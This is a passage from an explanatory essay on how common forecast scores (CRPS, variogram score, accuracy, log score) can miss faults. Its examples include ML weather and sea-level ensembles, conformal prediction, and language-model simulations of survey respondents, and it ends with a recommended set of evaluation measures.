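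Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) went further in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, training a coarser model on the energy score of the whole map. Accuracy was much the same as with the CRPS, except that forecasts were somewhat worse in the tropics. A version that mainly scored small neighborhoods did slightly better there. In a second set of experiments, every loss that treated scales explicitly made the maps more realistic.

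### Sea levels at eight stations

Learning from all locations jointly doesn't guarantee a good joint forecast either. In *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, Howard and Barnes (2026) trained a diffusion model to predict weekly sea levels at eight places on the US East Coast, from Maine to Florida, 2 to 12 weeks ahead. The model learns from and predicts all eight levels together, so a loss that scores each location separately can't explain its failures.

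They measured skill as

1 − (forecast's score / climatology's score),

where the climatology forecast is a set of sea levels from the same calendar week in past years. Positive values mean that the model is better. In tests on 2022 to 2025, its CRPS skill was positive at every station and every lead time. Its variogram skill was negative at every lead time. For the differences between stations, a random draw from past years was a better forecast than the model. The energy score mostly missed the problem, with positive skill at the shorter lead times and values close to zero at 8 and 12 weeks.

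Howard and Barnes used a *shuffle test* to find out how much each score depends on the relations between stations. They shuffled the ensemble members separately at each station, which keeps every station's forecast intact but destroys the correlations between stations, and recorded how much the skill fell. It barely fell under the energy score but fell a lot under the variogram score. The drop under the variogram score was also larger than climatology's after the same shuffling, so the model had learned something about how the stations vary together.

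The same comparison suggests that faulty correlations are only part of the problem. The model scored worse than climatology before shuffling and lost more from it, so it also scored worse afterward. Neither shuffled ensemble has any correlation between stations, so the remaining difference must come from the forecasts for individual stations.

This can happen even when the CRPS is good at each station. Suppose two stations always have the same sea level, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm. A forecast that is always 4 cm too high at one station and 4 cm too low at the other has a CRPS of 4 cm at each, better than climatology's 5.6 cm. But it puts the two sea levels 8 cm apart when they are always equal, so its variogram score (with p = 0.5) is 8, while climatology's is 0.

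The largest deficit in the study was for Atlantic City and the Battery in New York, whose sea levels have a correlation of 0.98. At that correlation, the difference between the stations varies only a fifth as much as the level at either one, so small errors matter a great deal. Howard and Barnes think the model may have made the correlation too high, but a correlation that was too low, or an offset like the one in the example, would also produce a deficit.

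### Would more data help?

Howard and Barnes had only 26 years of weekly data for training the sea-level model, so they repeated the test on Lorenz-96, which can generate as much data as needed. Lorenz-96 is a set of equations for 40 values around a circle that behaves like a very simple chaotic atmosphere. They trained diffusion models on the equivalent of 0.7 to 170 years of data.

In forecasts five days ahead, CRPS skill and variogram skill both improved with more data, but variogram skill stayed lower. At ten days, CRPS skill still improved with more data, while variogram skill stayed near zero. A simple linear regression showed the same pattern, so the gap isn't unique to diffusion models.

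They then compared forecasts for five days ahead from several kinds of ensemble. The "emulator" in the table is a neural network that makes a single forecast each time it runs, so they ran it many times from slightly different starting values to make an ensemble.

| Ensemble | Variogram skill divided by CRPS skill |
|---|---|
| True equations, tiny differences at the start | 1.02 |
| True equations, spread matched to the diffusion model | 0.91 |
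| Diffusion model | 0.75 |
| Emulator, two sizes of starting difference | 0.42 to 0.58 |

Howard and Barnes conclude that the gap comes from learning from data rather than from ensemble forecasting in general. The comparison favors the equations, though, because they also generated the test data, and no physics-based model of the real atmosphere is exact. The 0.91 also shows that a gap between the two skills doesn't prove the model is wrong, since even the true equations had one. The negative skill for sea levels is stronger evidence of a fault, because under a proper score like the variogram score, a forecast with the correct distribution can't do worse than climatology on average.

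FGN predicts regional weather well even though it learned from one location at a time, while the sea-level model learned from all stations together but gets the differences between them wrong. The two tests are too different for a direct comparison. FGN was trained on decades of six-hourly global maps and forecasts days ahead, when much of the weather is still predictable, and Alet and colleagues judged it on pooled scores rather than the variogram score. Still, the results show that the training loss alone doesn't determine whether a joint forecast is good. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, likewise argue that skill depends on how a model represents the weather, not only on whether it uses diffusion or the CRPS.

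### Ranges that are too narrow

The CRPS can also hide faults at a single location. In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) checked *coverage*, which is how often the actual weather falls within a forecast's stated range. A 90% range should contain the actual weather 90% of the time. They tested temperature and precipitation forecasts from GenCast, AIFS-ENS (ECMWF's operational version of AIFS-CRPS) and NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physics with machine learning. Most of the ranges were too narrow, though some of NeuralGCM's precipitation ranges were too wide.

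Coverage was worse for all three models on extreme days, when the temperature or precipitation was above the 95th percentile for that place and date. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because the test selects days by their outcome. Suppose a forecaster always gives the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of past weather. That range contains the outcome 90% of the time, as it should, but on days above the 95th percentile it never does. Lower coverage on extreme days therefore doesn't prove that a model is badly calibrated.

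Asch and colleagues correct the ranges with *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that adjusts ranges according to past misses. The simplest version adds a margin c to both ends of a 90% range. After each forecast, once the outcome is known, the rule is:

- if the outcome was outside the range, increase c by 0.9η;
- if it was inside, decrease c by 0.1η.

Here η sets the speed of adjustment. The margin stays level only when there are nine hits for every miss, which is 90% coverage. If it starts at c₀ and ends at c_T after T forecasts, the share of misses is

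0.1 + (c_T − c₀) / (ηT).

As long as the margin stays within bounds, the second term shrinks toward zero, regardless of the weather or how poor the original model is. In practice, Asch and colleagues adjust the percentiles that define the range instead of adding degrees or millimeters. Within days, average coverage was no more than one percentage point from the target. The CRPS hardly changed, so a ranking by CRPS would barely have reflected the fault or its correction.

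The guarantee applies to the long-run average, not to any particular kind of day. Coverage of extreme temperatures improved but stayed too low, and coverage of extreme precipitation improved only marginally. Because the method widens or narrows the range at both ends together, it also can't correct a forecast that is consistently too warm or too cold.

Each location, variable and lead time is corrected separately, which breaks the links between them. Asch and colleagues point to existing methods that can restore those links, but using them would give up the guarantee. Without those links, someone responsible for eight coastal towns would know only that each town's range contains the actual value 90% of the time. All eight ranges would be right at once 90% of the time if the misses always coincided, but only 43% if they were independent.

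## Which evaluations detect the distortion

A ranking by continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) barely changes when forecast ranges are too narrow, and a ranking by accuracy can favor a simulated population with no minority opinions. Other tests detect these faults, but each misses some other faults.

In a hypothetical example, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question. 80% of the first group and 40% of the second say yes, so 60% of people overall do. The table compares four ways of simulating their answers.

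| Simulated answers | Accuracy | Overall share of yes | Average variance within groups | Gap (first group minus second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's majority answer | 70% | 50% | 0 | 100 points |
| Random draws from the overall 60/40 split | 52% | 60% | 0.24 | 0 points |
| Random draws from each group's own split | 60% | 60% | 0.20 | 40 points |
| The same draws with the groups swapped | 44% | 60% | 0.20 | −40 points |
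| Real population | not applicable | 60% | 0.20 | 40 points |

Only the third model reproduces the share of yes answers in both groups, yet it is 10 points less accurate than the first, which never predicts a group's minority answer. The overall share is wrong for the first model but correct for the other three, including the one that reverses the groups. The average variance within groups doesn't reveal the reversal either. The gap between the groups distinguishes the third model from the others here, but a model that predicted yes for 90% of the first group and 50% of the second would also have a gap of 40 points, with an overall share 10 points too high.

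### Scores for single answers

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests how well 20 language models predict people's survey answers, moves in economic games and personality scores. Most tasks have two scores, one for individual predictions and one for the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of predicted and real values.

Claude Opus 4.6 ranked third on the individual scores and ninth on the distributional ones, and GPT 5.6 Sol fell from fourth to eleventh. Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, rose from 18th to second. The choice of tasks explains part of this, because three tasks in the individual ranking, including an economics contest, have no distributional score. But the order also changes within a single task. When the models predicted survey answers from demographics, GPT 5.6 Sol was the most accurate, at 32.4%, with a distance of 0.88. Centaur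 was right 24.7% of the time but had the smallest distance, 0.43.

The two kinds of score don't always conflict, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 were in the top three on both. But their dispersion ratios were only 0.70 and 0.53, compared with 0.93 for Centaur. The distributional score pools everyone, like the overall share in the table, so it can't show whether Centaur assigns its more varied answers to the right people.

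The two scores can also move in opposite directions as a researcher improves a single simulation. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gradually gave models more information about each person. This usually improved both accuracy and the match with the real distribution. But in 18 of the 69 steps the paper lists, one score improved while the other got worse, and in 12 of those 18, accuracy improved while the match got worse. Many of the changes were small, so chance may account for some of them.

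In one of the larger reversals, a Qwen3 model's accuracy on a question about immigration rose by 9% of its previous value, while the total variation distance grew from 0.20 to 0.22:

| Answer | Real respondents | Shorter profiles | Longer profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | 7.5% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Quite bad | 14.8% | 30.5% | 23.5% |
| Neither good nor bad | 35.7% | 22.0% | 23.3% |
| Quite good | 31.2% | 35.2% | 44.2% |
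| Very good | 10.8% | 6.6% | 3.5% |

With longer profiles, the model predicted "quite bad" less often, which was an improvement, but it overused "quite good" and nearly stopped predicting "very good".

A strictly proper score such as the log score doesn't reward the majority answer, but it barely changes when a group's estimated share is off by a few points. When the statisticians Wei Wang and Andrew Gelman fitted models to American survey data, clearly better models hardly improved the score. *3 reasons why you can't always use predictive performance* (Gelman, 2015) gives the example of a group whose true share is 40%. A model that estimates 41% has an expected log score of 0.6732, and one that estimates 44% has 0.6763. The scores differ by only 0.003 per person, but the gap between 41% and 44% matters in politics. Those were Mitt Romney's shares of the two-party vote in New Jersey and Oregon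 in 2012.

*Survey Statistics* (2026) calculates that telling these two models apart would take about 13,000 people in that one group. This figure is based on the noise in a single model's score. Scoring both models on the same people cancels most of the noise, so about 1,500 people are enough to make the difference twice its standard error. That is still a lot for one demographic group, and Gelman notes that researchers with so much data would normally divide it into finer groups.

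Individual scores also don't measure whether errors cancel when a researcher averages the predictions. Kennedy, Vehtari and Gelman (2023), in *Model validation for aggregate inferences in out-of-sample prediction*, give an example with two people whose true value is 0. One model predicts 0 and 1, so its mean squared error is 0.5 and its estimate of the average is off by 0.5. Another predicts −2 and 2, so its mean squared error is 4, but its estimate of the average is correct.

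This matters for *multilevel regression and poststratification*, a common polling method that predicts opinion in each demographic group and then weights the groups by their size in the population. *Using leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) ...* (Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) tested individual scoring on simulated populations with known true values. The scores identified the best and worst models for estimating the population average but ranked the others in the wrong order. Weighting people to match the population did not correct the order.

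Kennedy and colleagues instead score the average itself. They add up the groups' errors, weighted by size, before squaring the result:

[(N₁e₁ + … + N_Je_J) / (N₁ + … + N_J)]²,

where N is a group's size and e is the error in its predicted share. This is the right score for someone who needs only the average. In the opening table, it would be perfect for the model with the groups swapped, whose errors of −40 and +40 points cancel.

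### Totals that are right by accident

Such cancellation also happens in practice. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small language models label 500 tweets, 43.0% of which human labelers had marked as hate speech. One model, Zephyr, also marked exactly 43.0%, but its error rates imply that it missed 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 68 of the other 285.

Zephyr also had the highest macro-F1 of the three on this task, so neither the usual benchmark score nor the total revealed a problem. With the same error rates, it would label 28% of a collection as hate speech when the true share was 10%, and differences between groups would shrink to less than half their true size. The exact match also depended on the prompt, as three other prompts gave totals of 36.6%, 40.4% and 47.0%.

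On another task, labeling tweets by their views on abortion, Mistral had a macro-F1 of 0.65 and Qwen 0.55, but both labeled 43.9% of the tweets as opposing abortion. The true share was 67.5%. Kotte recommends reporting the rates of both kinds of error alongside the estimated share.

Checking whether individual cases look plausible reveals even less about the population as a whole. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had four inexpensive language models fill in a depression questionnaire for 120 demographic profiles, producing 28,800 responses. Among the responses with elevated scores, 97.3% satisfied a diagnostic rule that requires low mood or loss of interest, but about 90% would have done so by chance.

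Taken together, the responses did not resemble the US population. For cisgender profiles, 18.2% of responses reached the usual threshold for considering treatment, compared with 7.5% of adults in a national health survey. More than half of the responses fell in the mild range, compared with 15% of adults. None of the 14,400 responses for these profiles reached the most severe range, although about one in 170 adults does.

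The profiles' demographic mix differs from the population's, so the overall comparison is inexact. But scores were also too high in every group that Keough could compare with the survey, by 2.8 to 5.5 points on a 24-point scale. Depression scores have risen since most of the survey data were collected, but using the most recent survey reduced the excess by only about a point.

### The size and direction of group differences

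Keough's simulated patients also lacked some real differences between groups. In the national survey, Black adults score 0.33 points higher than White adults on average. In the simulation, they scored 0.13 points lower, a difference that chance could explain. That figure is an average over four models. Black adults scored about 0.2 points higher than White adults in two of them and 0.4 and 0.6 points lower in the other two, so an audit needs results for each model as well as for each group.

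da Silva and colleagues use separate measures for the faults in the opening table. Alongside accuracy, they calculate the distance between the answers of every pair of groups, once for the model and once for the survey. The ratio of the two median distances shows whether the model produces the right amount of variation between groups. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances shows whether the same pairs of groups are far apart, which they call structure.

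The overall score is the geometric mean of three numbers between 0 and 1, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. The demographics-blind baseline therefore scores 0, even though it matched or beat nearly every model on accuracy. Structure was the lowest of the three numbers in 159 of 164 tests. An ordinary average would almost double the models' mean score, from 0.24 to 0.45, because high accuracy would make up for missing structure.

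The separate measures also help in judging a proposed remedy. Fine-tuning models on Mexican survey data moved their average answer 0.038 closer to the real Mexican average, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the overall score for Mexico fell by 0.010, because the models' answers varied less between groups than before. A test based only on the national average would have shown only the improvement.

These measures can miss a complete reversal, however, because distances have no direction. If the shares of three groups that say yes are 80%, 60% and 40%, and a model predicts 40%, 60% and 80%, every distance between groups is correct. The model gets the maximum score for variation and structure, and an overall score of 0.90. The demographic correlation that Ma and colleagues used to test DVR keeps the sign of each difference and would be −1. A report on group differences should therefore include at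 least one signed measure.

### Dependence between answers

All the measures so far score one question at a time, so they can't detect errors in how the answers depend on each other, just as separate rain forecasts for two towns don't give the chance of rain in both. The shuffle test on sea-level forecasts showed that some joint scores barely change when such errors are present, so it helps to compare the correlations between answers directly.

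Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared real and simulated answers for a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Among the real participants, belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with environmental action, measured by a task people did to get trees planted. In answers simulated by GPT-4o-mini, the correlation was 0.39, and two prompts that were more elaborate raised it to 0.49 and 0.75. Someone studying the simulated data would conclude that changing people's beliefs changes their behavior far more than the real data suggest.

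Keough compared correlations between depression symptoms across simulated groups and found that they differed more than chance would explain, especially between income groups and between transgender and cisgender profiles. These differences alone don't prove an error, since symptoms may also combine differently in real groups. Stronger evidence came from a *factor model*, which explains correlations through shared underlying causes. It fitted every simulated group worse than the group's real counterpart. Subtracting a constant from each group's scores could correct the averages but would leave the correlations unchanged.

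### Effects of an intervention

Researchers also use simulated people to predict the effect of a message or policy, which is the difference in outcomes between people who receive it and people who don't. A model can predict both groups' outcomes closely and still get this difference wrong. If a message raises support from 60% to 65%, a model that predicts 62% with and without the message is off by at most 3 points but predicts no effect, while a model that predicts a rise from 50% to 55% is off by 10 points each time but gets the effect exactly right.

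Participants in the climate experiment received either no intervention or one of eleven, such as a text about the scientific consensus. Li and Ji had three small language models predict each person's belief, support for climate policies and environmental action on scales from 0 to 100, and compared the predictions with those of two regression models fitted to human data. The language models' average error per person was only 7% larger than the regressions', but their average error in predicting the interventions' effects was more than twice as large, at about 9 points compared with 4.

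The comparison favors the regressions, because they learned from human answers, but it shows that methods with similar errors for individuals can have very different errors in the effects. Across countries, the two kinds of error were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.10.

Li and Ji then chose a prompt the way a researcher without experimental results would have to, by testing several on people who had received no intervention. The prompt with the smallest individual errors in all three models included the answers of six similar respondents. But it made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of environmental action, the error in the estimated effect rose from 8 to 44 points.

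Another prompt, which had the model reason from a person's values to their behavior, improved the estimates of effects in eight of the nine combinations but did not consistently do better on the test of individual errors. It also raised the correlation between belief and action to 0.75, so better estimates of effects don't guarantee realistic dependence either.

Li and Ji call their main criterion "statistical realism", but it is the average absolute error for each person, a per-instance score. The study therefore provides less evidence about whether a simulation that matches the full distribution of answers would also estimate effects well. In principle it might not, because a simulation could match how people answer without a message and still mispredict how they would answer after reading it.

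### A minimal test

A basic evaluation of a simulated population should report these measures side by side:

| Property | Measure | Example of a fault it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers | Log or Brier score, with accuracy for reference | Overconfidence |
| Overall shares | Difference from the real share of each answer | Too many majority answers |
| Spread within groups | Dispersion ratio in each group | Everyone in a group answers alike |
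| Differences between groups | Signed gaps, compared with the real ones | Exaggerated, missing or reversed gaps |
| Dependence | Correlations between questions, within groups | Unrealistic combinations of answers |
| Effects, if the study needs them | Difference between treated and untreated people | An intervention that appears to work but doesn't |

For a classifier that counts documents, the two error rates in each group replace the spread within groups. A combined score is convenient for ranking, but the separate results show what needs fixing.

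The scores mean little without baselines. Giving everyone their group's most common answer shows how much accuracy is possible without any variety within groups. Drawing everyone's answer from the overall distribution shows how good the fit can look without any group differences. A fresh sample of real people shows how close a perfect simulation could be expected to come to the target. Huang and colleagues estimated this remaining distance by resampling the human answers. Across their tasks, the best model's distance from the human distribution was on average 4.6 times as large as that estimate.

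**Sampling error.** Simulating more people reduces random variation but not bias. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, simulated samples stopped getting closer to the real distribution after about 50 to 100 people, while samples of real people kept getting closer. The number of real people also limits a test's precision. With 100 real people in each group of the opening table, the measured gap of 40 points has a margin of error of about 13 points, which rules out a gap of 0 or 100 but not one of 30. With 1,000 per group, the margin is about 4 points. Researchers comparing two models should score both on the same people and report the uncertainty of the difference.

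**Held-out groups.** A model that has learned each group's answers from its training data may score well on those groups without being able to predict a new group's answers. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on nearly 650,000 records of human behavior. Distributional scores improved by 46% to 63% and individual scores by 4% to 12%. The test records were new, but they came from the same sources as the training records, so the gains may not extend to other populations.

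Kennedy and colleagues describe a stricter procedure. The researcher removes all the answers from one demographic group, fits the model to the remaining groups and predicts the missing answers. After repeating this for every group, the researcher combines the errors into a score for the population average, as in the formula above, and can also examine each group's error separately. For a language model fine-tuned on surveys, this could mean leaving out one country at a time. To test predictions of the effects of new interventions, the researcher needs to hold out whole experiments with known results. Where no suitable experiment exists, Li and Ji suggest running a small pilot study with real people.
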